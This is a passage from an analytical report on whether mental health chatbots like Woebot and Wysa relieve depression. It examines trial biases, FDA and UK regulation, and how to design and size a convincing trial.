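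Subtracting 0.32 from every chatbot result measured against a waiting list would therefore be a mistake. Cuijpers and colleagues also left out programs that people use without human support, which is how most people use a chatbot.

### Hope and attention from any app

An app can make people feel better because they expect it to, or because daily reminders and questions feel like attention. Researchers call this the digital placebo effect. In the first Woebot trial, the program's opening messages offered further reassurance by mentioning that a psychologist was "keeping an eye on things", though not in real time. Students given the e-book received no such message.

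To measure the effect, researchers need a sham program. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal sham as having the same design, components and length of treatment as the real program, but not its active ingredient. This is difficult for a therapy chatbot because nobody is sure what the active ingredient is. An ordinary conversation would be a reasonable sham if the active ingredient is the CBT exercise, but it would contain the treatment if the active ingredient is the conversation itself.

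*Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 trials with sham programs and 5,680 participants. The table shows its results beside those of Cuijpers and colleagues. Each figure is the improvement within a group from start to finish, so it does not measure the effect of treatment.

| Group | Improvement in depression (g) | 95% confidence interval |
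|---|---|---|
| Waiting list, psychotherapy trials | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| Usual care, psychotherapy trials | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Sham program, all trials | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Sham program, people who were not patients | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.46 |
| Sham program, people with a psychiatric disorder | 0.69 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| Psychotherapy | 1.48 | 1.40 to 1.57 |

People with sham programs improved by 0.44, but that is not the size of the digital placebo effect. As Hosono and colleagues acknowledge, the trials had no untreated groups, so the figure also includes natural recovery. Subtracting the improvement on waiting lists gives a very rough estimate of what the sham added:

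all sham programs: 0.44 − 0.37 = 0.07

people with a psychiatric disorder: 0.69 − 0.37 = 0.32

With a standard deviation of 6, these correspond to about 0.4 and 2 PHQ-9 points. The larger figure is probably more relevant to treating depression, since the psychotherapy trials also recruited people with depression. But some of the patients given sham programs had insomnia or post-traumatic stress disorder instead, and the waiting lists may have slowed recovery. A digital placebo effect of 2 points could explain most of Woebot's 2.5-point advantage over the e-book, while an effect of 0.4 points would explain very little of it.

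The sham programs also varied in how much they could raise participants' hopes. Hosono and colleagues accepted some that only removed the active part, such as a locked version with just a survey and a short introductory video. In nine of the 30 trials, only the investigators or assessors were blinded, so participants could know they had the sham.

A convincing sham does not always improve mood. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, all but one participant believed the app was a real treatment, but their depression scores did not change significantly.

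### Rating yourself when you know what you got

In a drug trial, patients usually don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill. In most chatbot trials, people know they have the chatbot, and they also fill in the questionnaire used to judge whether it worked. They may report feeling slightly better than they do because they are grateful or think they ought to feel better by now.

Some students in the first Woebot trial were fond of the program. One wrote, "I love Woebot so much. I hope we can be friends forever." On average, the Woebot group rated their satisfaction at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 in the e-book group.

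Slightly generous answers can produce a difference of 2.5 points on the PHQ-9, because a person only has to lower two or three of the nine answers by one step each. In the online MYLO trial, average depression scores shifted by 1 to 2 points within minutes.

There seems to be no good estimate of how much this inflates the results of chatbot trials, but the conditions for it are common. Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, rated only 30% of 169 app trials at low risk of bias from unblinded participants or staff.

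Hosono and colleagues' analysis provides some indirect evidence. If people rate themselves as worse when they know they have the sham, control groups should improve least in trials where only the investigators were blinded. These groups improved by 0.47 in those trials, compared with 0.35 where only participants were blinded and 0.54 where both were. The differences were not significant, and they do not show whether people rate themselves as better when they know they have the real program, so they are only mildly reassuring.

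Woebot's own results are better evidence against a large bias. Students who wanted to make Woebot look good would presumably also have reported less anxiety and more pleasant feelings, but the groups did not differ on those scales. In the 2021 trial of Woebot for substance problems, participants knew whether they had the program or were waiting for it. The waiting list, hope about a new app and self-report all favoured Woebot, yet depression fell by the same amount in both groups. This suggests that these biases don't reliably create an apparent benefit, though they may exaggerate a real one.

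### When more of one group drops out

In the first Woebot trial, 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The researchers estimated the missing scores using multiple imputation and assumed that they were "missing at random", meaning that people who left would have scored like similar people who stayed.

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* reports that the students who dropped out did not have significantly different starting scores from those who stayed. That is reassuring, but starting scores cannot show how the dropouts felt two weeks later. For example, a student in the e-book group who had recovered may have lost interest in the study, and $10 was little incentive to return.

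We can calculate how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the result. The groups' final PHQ-9 averages were 2.53 points apart. Combining the two published standard errors gives the uncertainty of that gap:

standard error = √(0.81² + 0.71²) ≈ 1.08

In a trial of this size, a gap has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, so the smallest significant gap is about 2.16 points. The missing students made up 31% of the e-book group, so if their true scores were 1 point lower than estimated, the group's average would fall by 0.31 points.

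error that removes significance = (2.53 − 2.16) ÷ 0.31 ≈ 1.2 points

error that removes the gap = 2.53 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 8.2 points

If the missing e-book readers had averaged 12.5 instead of about 13.7, the trial's one positive result would no longer have been significant. An error of that size, 1.2 points, is quite possible. Erasing the whole difference would take an error of 8.2 points, which is hard to believe. Those students would have had to average about 5.5, near the bottom of the mild range, when the rest of their group hardly changed. Dropout could therefore have made the result significant, but it probably did not create the whole difference.

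This calculation assumes that the imputation gave the missing readers about the same average as the rest of their group, and that the estimates for the missing Woebot users are correct. It also keeps the standard error fixed and ignores the adjustment for starting scores. The 31% is somewhat uncertain too, because the paper's counts are inconsistent. If the missing readers instead got worse, Woebot's true advantage was larger than the published one.

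In most app trials, more people drop out of the app group than the comparison group. Kraiss and colleagues found average dropout of 28.0% in app groups and 23.7% in comparison groups. Some people presumably leave because the app isn't helping, so those who stay look better than the full group would.

People's reasons for dropping out matter more than the difference in dropout rates. Suppose the dropouts in both groups were 3 points more depressed than the researchers assumed. The errors would nearly cancel out, leaving the comparison wrong by only 0.13 points. If only the app group's dropouts were more depressed than assumed, the trial would exaggerate the benefit by 0.84 points.

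### Stopping after a few weeks

If a trial gives its final questionnaire early, a temporary improvement in mood can look like successful treatment. In the first Woebot trial, the final questionnaire covered roughly the two weeks of use, when any novelty effect would have been near its strongest.

App trials last about six weeks on average, according to Kraiss and colleagues. In the 18-trial chatbot analysis summarised by Tieu and colleagues, ten trials lasted four weeks or less, and only two had a three-month follow-up. Campbell reports that the effects on depression and anxiety in that analysis were no longer significant at three months. The benefit may fade, or the estimate from so few trials may have been too imprecise to detect a lasting benefit.

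Evidence from other apps is more encouraging. The Mental Elf reports that in Linardon and colleagues' larger analysis, the benefits held across various lengths of follow-up. Waiting lists make lasting benefits difficult to study, because researchers usually give the waiting group the program after a few weeks, which leaves no comparison group.

### Choosing what to report

With four outcomes, as in the first Woebot trial, a program that does nothing can easily produce a positive result by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one reaches P < .05 is:

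1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

A trial that measures several outcomes may show a benefit on one of them by chance. Depression, anxiety and mood tend to move together, so this is somewhat less likely than if they were independent. It becomes more likely if researchers can also choose among time points, exclusions and statistical tests after seeing the data, and readers can't detect those choices if the trial was not publicly registered. Publication bias has a similar effect across trials, because those that find a benefit are more likely to be published.

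Selective reporting is also a concern in trials with sham programs. Hosono and colleagues rated four of their 30 trials as having a high risk of bias, most often because of how researchers chose which results to report. The control groups in those four trials improved by only 0.06, compared with about 0.5 in the others. A control group that hardly improves makes the tested program look better, but Hosono and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the control groups to one trial in which the control group got worse.

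A company with a financial interest in a trial's result may help choose the comparator, the outcomes and the date when recruitment stops, and it may later write the press release. Choosing a comparator that the chatbot can easily outperform breaks no rule, and no statistical correction can fix it afterwards. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much company involvement changes the results of chatbot trials.

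Company involvement does not guarantee a favourable result, as Woebot Health's trials with substance users and new mothers showed. A company's influence is easier to see in how it presents results, as in Woebot Health's announcement of the substance-use results.

### Does it matter why people feel better?

Defenders of chatbots can reply that hope and attention are part of therapy too. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites an estimate from research on supportive talking therapy that nearly a third of the improvement in depression came from spontaneous recovery and nearly half from factors common to all therapies, which leaves about a fifth for specific techniques. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* estimates that spontaneous change accounts for 35% of the treatment effect in depression.

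This is a good reply if the question is whether someone is better off with a chatbot than without one, since a person who feels better because a program checks in every day still feels better. But it does not show that the person needs a chatbot rather than something cheaper, such as a mood diary with reminders, or that the CBT works. Some of the hope may also come from joining a university study, and people who download the app at home would not get that part.

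Another reply is that some benefits last too long to be a brief burst of enthusiasm. Women in the Mexican trial of Mindsurf were still better off after six months, although most had stopped using the app, and Kai's users kept their advantage for three months after the program ended. These results suggest that novelty isn't the whole explanation, but they don't rule out a placebo effect, which may also last. After excluding one two-year trial, Hosono and colleagues found no sign that sham groups improved less in longer trials.

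Defenders can also argue that many people would otherwise get no help, so a comparison with no help is the right one. The guidance in *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* accepts a waiting list as a realistic control where long waits are normal, as in the NHS, and no treatment where people do not usually receive care. For a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to such people, a trial of this kind is more useful than a comparison with a sham app.

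A trial's waiting list may not resemble ordinary life. People on it have been promised a new program in four weeks, so they have more reason to put off helping themselves than people who simply lack access to care. Real waiting lists can also include more treatment than researchers expect. In the NHS trial, patients without Wysa had nearly six therapy sessions in twelve weeks. Even with a realistic comparison group, participants still know which group they are in, some drop out, and researchers choose what to report.

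## What must a company show before it can claim to treat depression?

In the United States, a company normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to claim that its chatbot treats depression. The FDA's rules for existing psychiatric software call for well-controlled clinical trials. A company that says only that its chatbot supports well-being can launch it without showing the FDA any evidence. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device built on generative AI, for mental health or anything else.

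### Support or treatment?

Whether an app counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, which regulators judge largely from what the company says about it. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices as products intended to "diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition". The FDA revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products in January 2026. A wellness product may claim to help with stress management or mental acuity, but not to help treat an anxiety disorder, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker run by an app maker. The same breathing exercise could therefore be a wellness product in one app and part of a medical device in another.

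Some products make claims that are clearly either wellness or medical. Slingshot AI presents its generative chatbot Ash as support for stress and relationship problems, which is a wellness claim. Click Therapeutics' app Motivista has FDA clearance for "the treatment of negative symptoms of schizophrenia", which is a medical claim.

Woebot Health and Wysa have come closer to claiming that their chatbots provide treatment. In the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study*, Woebot Health claims that its chatbot creates a bond "comparable to that achieved between patients and human therapists". The small print states that the FDA has not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's versions for adults, adolescents or new mothers. Wysa offers NHS services support to "optimise clinical outcomes", while a disclaimer on the same page warns that Wysa "cannot and will not offer medical or clinical advice".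 These disclaimers may be legally compatible with the claims, but a patient could easily take the claims as a promise of treatment.

Claims about well-being can also rest on much weaker research. A 12-week trial with 350 NHS staff found that Wysa improved their mental well-being, according to an article in Medical Device Network. The trial used questionnaires, app data and focus groups, and the article mentions no comparison group.

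A line based on intended use has a weakness, because people use products for purposes their makers never mention. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of intended use. Someone may open a wellness app because of stress at work and still be using it months later, when they are seriously depressed.

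### Routes to the American market

The FDA has several routes for digital products, and they demand very different amounts of evidence.

| Route | Who uses it | What the company must show first |
|---|---|---|
| General wellness | Makers of low-risk products that make no claim to treat an illness | Nothing |
| 510(k) clearance | Makers of devices similar to one already on the market | That the device is as safe and effective as the earlier one |
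| De Novo | Makers of new kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Makers of the highest-risk devices | The same, in the FDA's most demanding review |
| TEMPO pilot | Up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care | Adequate safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit |

EndeavorRx, a treatment for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, went through the De Novo route in 2020, which created a category that some later psychiatric apps used for 510(k) clearance. A 510(k) application depends on similarity to an earlier device, but for psychiatric apps used alongside ordinary care, the FDA sets extra conditions that include well-controlled trials. Pamela Scott, an FDA official, said the agency typically expects these trials to be randomised and double-blind, according to Law360.

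In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, an app that combines a memory exercise with short CBT lessons, to treat depression in adults who already take antidepressants. Its makers had tested it against a sham app. Rejoyn is not a chatbot, and its clearance covers use alongside medication, so it is a limited precedent for a program that replaces a therapist.

Clearance also has commercial value. Bradley Karlin, of the US health research agency ARPA-H, told the FDA's advisers that insurers favour cleared prescription products and do not yet cover standalone conversational ones.

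### What Breakthrough designation means

Woebot Health and Wysa have both advertised a Breakthrough Device designation from the FDA. The designation gives a company more frequent discussions with FDA staff while it develops a device, and priority when it applies for authorisation. To qualify, a company must show a reasonable expectation that its device could treat or diagnose a serious condition more effectively. It does not need to have proved this, and the device must still meet the usual standard for authorisation.

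HLTH reported that Woebot Health received its designation in 2021 for WB001, a treatment for postpartum depression. The designation did not cover Woebot's free public app. Wysa announced its designation in May 2022, although Medical Device Network dates it to 2021. It covered a chatbot that delivers CBT to adults with chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. Neither product had received FDA authorisation when Woebot closed.

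### Why Woebot closed

Aguilar reported in STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) that founder Alison Darcy blamed Woebot's closure on the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements, which had been a problem even before the company began working out how to add generative AI. Darcy also argues that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it. A company in Woebot's position had to pay for trials of a scripted program while its potential users were getting used to ChatGPT.

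Darcy's account is plausible, but it is a founder's explanation of her own company's failure. The evidence may also have been a problem. In the largest trial of Woebot with new mothers, depression did not fall significantly more with the chatbot than on a waiting list. That trial may have tested a different program from WB001, but a similar result for WB001 would have made authorisation difficult however much the company spent.

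### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should judge generative mental health devices. The main example was an imaginary chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depressive disorder who were not in therapy.

The committee recommended evidence well beyond what most chatbot trials have provided. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members supported "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls". They wanted outcomes besides the PHQ-9, such as patients' daily functioning, and a count of the dangerous messages a program missed. They also wanted few restrictions on who could take part, and testing that began under a clinician's supervision.

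Members were more worried about a chatbot that people could get without a prescription. They would consider one only for mild depression, and only with evidence as strong as that required for supervised use. If the program also diagnosed its users, its diagnoses would need to closely match those of clinicians and rule out other illnesses. The committee called for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial time. Few trials of these chatbots would qualify, since most have lasted weeks and many had authors from the company.

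At the meeting, Caroline Pearson reported that her organisation, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, had found self-guided digital tools effective for people with untreated mild to moderate depression and anxiety. John Torous, a committee member, objected that many of the studies used waiting lists or inactive controls. Pearson agreed the concern was valid and offered to share the results by type of control.

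Nicholas Jacobson presented the Therabot trial at the same meeting where Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. The trial is consistent with Trainum's statement if a comparison with a waiting list does not count as high-quality evidence. Therabot would need at least one more trial to meet the committee's preference.

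### What the FDA has done since

The committee only advises the FDA, which has not yet turned that advice into rules. The agency lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments as "under construction", with no publication date.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical device. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page introducing it, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the paper's main proposals. The FDA would rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It would then assess the device somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with standard tests followed by some form of clinical check. That check could be a prospective study or a review of the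 device's answers to old patient records.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is a good way to notice that a chatbot has started giving dangerous advice, but it usually lacks the comparison group needed to tell reliably whether the chatbot relieves depression. Lenz, who advises device companies, notes that the FDA has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it.

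The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports rating devices by their independence and potential harm, but warns that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment.

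The TEMPO pilot already lets a few companies make medical claims before they have authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that two of the first four participants offer mental health products. SonderMind offers an app for use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic, a London company, offers Unpacked, an AI voice agent that delivers CBT by telephone. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, the calls last 20 minutes, and a clinician reviews each patient's sessions and can take over. Limbic's patients will be people with clinically significant depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

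Entry to the FDA's TEMPO pilot for digital health devices is selective, and Limbic submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies. The pilot requires clinician-supervised care, and the FDA expects companies to apply for authorisation later (*TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*). But the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot (*Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, 2026).

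Medicare will pay participants under a scheme that rewards better patient outcomes. Unless the scheme accounts for patients who would have improved anyway, it could pay Limbic for recoveries that Unpacked did not cause.

### What the United Kingdom requires

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. Devices fall into classes by risk. The makers of most Class I devices declare for themselves that their products meet the rules, while a Class IIa device needs a certificate from an independent body.

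Limbic was the first company to get a Class IIa certificate for a mental health AI product, Limbic Access, which collects information from people referring themselves for therapy. The certificate shows that an outside body checked this referral tool, but it is not evidence that talking to a Limbic chatbot relieves depression.

NICE has separate evidence standards for digital technology, which require stronger evidence for a product that treats patients than for one that gives information or helps run a service. In 2023 it conditionally recommended three digital therapies for adults with depression (Beating the Blues, Deprexis and Space from Depression), but not Wysa. The three were to be used with a therapist's or practitioner's support while the NHS gathered more evidence.

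In 2025, NICE conditionally recommended Wysa's referral assistant for handling referrals, not for treating depression. A referral tool can be worth buying if patients complete more forms and clinicians spend less time on assessments, even if nobody's mood changes. Wysa reports that 91% of people who start a self-referral finish it, and that the tool saves clinicians 30 minutes per assessment. These results are useful if they hold up, but they are not evidence that Wysa can treat depression.

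A company can make it hard to tell whether its chatbot treats depression or helps a health service manage its workload by studying both together. The ISRCTN registry entry for Wysa's Dorset study lists referral numbers and clinicians' time among the main outcomes, alongside depression and anxiety scores. The study could succeed on referrals and fail on symptoms, in which case the headline "Wysa works in the NHS" would be partly true even though the study hadn't shown that Wysa treats depression.

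Wysa also advertises that it was the first AI mental health app to meet DCB 0129, an NHS standard for clinical safety. The standard requires a manufacturer to identify and manage the ways its software could harm patients, so a program could meet it without having any effect on depression.

### American states that restrict AI therapy

Some American states have set their own rules without waiting for the FDA. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. A Nevada law passed the same year bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and restricts what companies can do with users' data.

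The Illinois ban applies no matter how well a program performs in trials. It protects people from bad chatbots but would also deny them an effective one. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so whether the ban applies again depends on the product's wording.

Fierce Healthcare reported that more states were introducing measures against autonomous AI therapy in summer 2026. App developers, policymakers and mental health advocates told Fortune (2025) that the patchwork of state measures does not do enough to protect users or hold makers of harmful products accountable. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the chatbot company Earkick, said millions of people already use these tools and are "not going back".

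### How strict should the proof be?

Those who want lighter rules point out that people will talk to chatbots whatever the FDA decides. MedTech Dive cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of large language model users said they had used one for mental health. The makers of general chatbots do not claim to treat depression, so they need no trial. Jacobson told the committee that regulation should take this unregulated use into account, and warned against rigid rules that tie each product to one diagnosis or a prescription. Woebot's closure supports his argument, because Woebot sought authorisation and gave up, while ChatGPT stayed available though its makers never applied.

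How much patients lose from this depends on whether purpose-built chatbots are better than general ones. The ChatMind trial gives little reason to think they are better for depression, because ChatGPT users improved about as much. Safety may be a stronger reason to want purpose-built programs on the market. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study language models, told the committee that general chatbots can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance about self-harm. Limbic's clinicians get an alert when a patient seems to be at risk.

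People who argue for strict proof worry about the effects of an official label. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said the FDA had already cleared some digital devices on limited evidence. He warned that a company could use authorisation to defend itself when harmed patients seek redress. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research wanted randomised trials and considered the 510(k) route inappropriate. She also doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed a warning on an app. If the label leads such a patient to rely on an ineffective chatbot, it may delay treatment that would have helped.

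Requiring strict proof seems the better policy for any product that claims to treat depression. Lowering the standard would not stop anyone from using ChatGPT, and it would make the authorised alternatives harder to trust. Regulators can deal with general chatbots separately, for instance by acting against those that falsely claim to be licensed therapists, as Agnew and Ong urged. The cost of trials remains an obstacle for small companies. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggested funding trials in phases, so that a chatbot that passes an early test can move quickly to a larger one. Public money could also pay for trials that no company controls, as it did for Wysa's trial in the NHS.

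## What trial would settle whether a chatbot improves mood?

A good trial could settle the question for one program and one group of patients, but not for every chatbot. To support a claim that a program treats depression, researchers would need roughly 700 adults diagnosed with it, a comparison group that suits the claim, interviewers who do not know who was given the chatbot, and at least six months of follow-up.

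### From the claim to the design

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot relieves depression in adults who are not in therapy, much like the hypothetical product that the FDA's advisers discussed in November 2025. Before anyone joins the trial, a clinician should diagnose depression in a structured interview rather than rely on a high PHQ-9 score, which grief, heavy drinking or a thyroid problem can also cause. The advisers wanted a similar check before a doctor prescribes such a chatbot, according to the FDA summary of the meeting. If clinicians repeat the interview at the end, researchers can also report how many people have recovered.

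The trial needs one primary outcome. An interviewer-scored scale, such as the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, would suit a claim about depression. The PHQ-9 can be a secondary outcome, to let readers compare the result with earlier trials. A company that also wants to claim that its chatbot improves mood should add a scale of current feelings, such as the PANAS.

The main measurement should be timed to fit the usual course of the disorder and the expected length of treatment, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the FDA's advisers. An eight-week program with the main measurement at twelve weeks would be reasonable. The evidence for choosing eight weeks is weak. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis, suggests that scripted chatbots may work best over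 four to eight weeks, but its subgroup analysis found no significant effect of length. The case for waiting until week twelve is stronger, because by then a questionnaire about the past two weeks no longer covers the period when the program was new and exciting.

Interviewers should measure depression again at six months and preferably at a year. Many episodes of depression lift within months without treatment, so the comparison group may catch up. In that case the chatbot would have sped up recovery, which is useful but less than a lasting benefit. The comparison group must not get the chatbot before the follow-up ends, so a three-month waiting list like the one in the NHS trial of Wysa would be too short.

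Participants will usually know whether they have a chatbot, but a trial can keep this from the people who assess them. In the NHS trial, the researchers who evaluated outcomes did not know which group each participant was in, according to its ISRCTN registry entry. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025) also describes its 285-participant trial of a scripted chatbot as assessor-blinded. Blinding assessors does much more when an interviewer has to judge how depressed someone is than when participants rate themselves, because assessors have hardly any influence on self-ratings.

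Even if interviewers aren't told who used the chatbot, a participant may mention it or describe their symptoms as milder than they are. The researchers should ask participants not to reveal their group, and ask the interviewers to guess it at the end. Many correct guesses would be a warning sign of bias but not proof, since interviewers could also guess from participants' improvement if the treatment works.

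Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publicly register the primary outcome, when it will be measured, the statistical test and the rules for excluding data. They also need a plan for people who stop using the chatbot. These people may still be in the study, so the interviewers should try to reach everyone.

### Which comparator suits which claim?

The right comparator depends on what the company wants to say.

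| Question | Comparator | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot worth offering? | Usual care | Patients do better when a service adds it |
| Does the therapy content matter? | A sham chatbot or a simple program | The exercises add something to attention and hope |
| Can it replace a therapist? | Therapist-led CBT | Patients lose little by having the chatbot instead |
| Can it work without supervision? | The same chatbot with a clinician involved | Patients do about as well without the clinician |

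A health service deciding whether to buy a chatbot needs the comparison with usual care. The researchers have to record what that care consists of and all the costs. In the NHS trial, researchers planned to collect data on treatment, medication, the cost of introducing Wysa and patients' own expenses, according to ISRCTN.

In 2026, usual care may include ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues told their control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the three-week trial. That makes sense for testing whether a chatbot has any effect. In a trial to decide whether a service should pay for one, researchers should let the control group do whatever they normally would and ask them what they did. If many of them already confide in ChatGPT, a purpose-built program may add little.

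For the second question, a sham version of a CBT chatbot could ask about the user's day, record their mood and send the same reminders, but leave out the exercises. This would test the CBT exercises rather than the conversation. The FDA also looks for similar amounts of use in both groups and an independent check of the blinding before the main trial starts.

Testing whether a chatbot can replace therapists requires a non-inferiority trial, and the trial's size depends heavily on the margin. If the standard deviation is 6 points on the PHQ-9 and the treatments are equally good, a margin of 2 points requires about 140 people per group, while a margin of 1 point requires about 565. The trial also needs either a comparison therapy of proven benefit or a third group without therapy, as in the Kai trial.

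The comparison with a supervised chatbot comes from the FDA committee, which thought it might be important for a program working alone to do as well as one with human involvement. Nobody has shown that Therabot or Kai can do this, because both trials included monitoring by staff.

### Does the conversation itself help?

A trial could separate the effect of the conversation from that of the CBT by giving three groups the same lessons and exercises in different forms.

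| Group | How people take the course | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | They read each lesson and type their thoughts into boxes | |
| Scripted chat | A program presents the same material as messages, with fixed replies | The chat format |
| Generative chat | A language model leads the same exercises in its own words | Language understanding and generated wording together |

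A fourth group could separate the effect of understanding messages from the effect of wording replies. Its chatbot would use a language model to interpret each message and select a reply written by a person, which is how Woebot Health mostly used such models. If this version did as well as the generative one, companies could benefit from better understanding while clinicians still approved every sentence.

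All the groups need the same reminders at the same times. Students in the first Woebot trial valued the daily check-ins, and a web page can send those too. But the researchers should not force everyone to spend equal time on the course, because one way conversation could help is by making people enjoy the chatbot enough to stay with it longer.

The hardest part is keeping the content the same, because a generative chatbot may give advice that is not in the course. The researchers would have to read a sample of transcripts and count how many exercises each person completed. They could tell participants that the trial compares several forms of a self-help course, so that nobody thinks they were given a placebo.

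The closest existing trial, by Campellone and colleagues, compared scripted and generative versions of Woebot. But it had no group that read pages instead of using a chatbot, and it did not treat mood as an outcome. A proper test would be expensive because it would need hundreds of people in each group, plus a usual-care group to show whether any of the courses worked.

### Does a single exercise lift someone's mood?

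An app maker may claim that a breathing exercise makes people feel better immediately. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, covers symptoms over two weeks, so it can't test this. To test it, researchers can randomise whether the app sends each prompt, a design called a micro-randomised trial.

Suppose 100 people use an app for four weeks. Three times a day, the app randomly either offers a CBT exercise or sends a neutral message, such as a quiz question. Half an hour later, it asks the user to rate their mood from 0 to 10. That makes 84 occasions per person and 8,400 in all.

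Each person is compared with themselves, so the design can detect small effects with few people. Suppose someone's mood typically varies by 2 points between occasions, and the exercise's effect varies by half a point between people. If everyone answered every time, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of about 0.2 points.

The design works best for effects that fade quickly. Someone who learns to question a gloomy thought on Monday may do so unprompted after a neutral message on Tuesday, which would make the exercise look less useful than it was. People may also ignore the mood question when they feel worst. Improving someone's mood for half an hour, even many times, may not lead to recovery from depression, so a company could not use this trial in place of the longer one.

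### How many people?

For a simple comparison of two averages, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of .05, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. Because *d* is squared, halving the expected effect quadruples the number of people needed.

| True effect (*d*) | PHQ-9 points, if the standard deviation is 6 | People needed per group | People to recruit per group, if 30% drop out |
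|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 2.6 | 81 | 116 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 251 | 359 |
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 392 | 560 |

The extra recruits in the last column replace participants lost to dropout, but they do not correct the bias that arises if the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other.

An effect of 0.25 is a sensible basis for planning, because weak comparators and small trials may have inflated the average of 0.40 that Yuan and colleagues found for depression. The trial would have 718 people in two groups of 359. With 251 left in each group, the margin of error would be about 1 point on the PHQ-9. If the chatbot had no effect, the trial would therefore probably rule out the 2-point benefit that the NHS researchers considered worthwhile.

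Anxiety would be a poor choice of primary outcome for a CBT chatbot. Yuan and colleagues found an average effect of 0.03, and detecting an effect that small would take more than 17,000 people per group.

### Were 70 students enough for the first Woebot trial?

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* states that 70 people gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. The formula gives a very different answer:

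15.7 ÷ 0.4² ≈ 98 per group, or 196 in total

Fitzpatrick and her co-authors based their calculation on an analysis that adjusts for starting scores. This is legitimate and can save a lot of people. If starting scores predict final scores well, the adjustment removes much of the variation between people, and the number needed shrinks by a factor of 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. For 35 people per group to be enough, *r* has to be about 0.8:

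98 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 35 per group

The paper does not give the assumed correlation. A value of 0.8 is optimistic for a questionnaire about symptoms that are supposed to change during the trial. With a correlation of 0.6, the trial would have needed about 63 people per group, and a trial of 70 people would have had only a 55% chance of detecting the effect. The dropout rates imply that 56 students provided final scores, which would have lowered the chance to about 70% even with a correlation of 0.8.

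The trial found a significant effect, but a small trial can do so only when its estimate is large. With a correlation of 0.6, the smallest effect that would be significant with 70 people is about 0.38. If Woebot's true effect was 0.2, the trial could have reached significance only by estimating it at nearly twice its size. The published 0.44 may therefore be too high, which is a reason not to use it to plan a new trial.

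Adjusting for starting scores is still a good idea in a larger trial. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment would reduce the number of people needed per group from 251 to about 188. A cautious team would recruit all 251 anyway and treat the adjustment as a safety margin.

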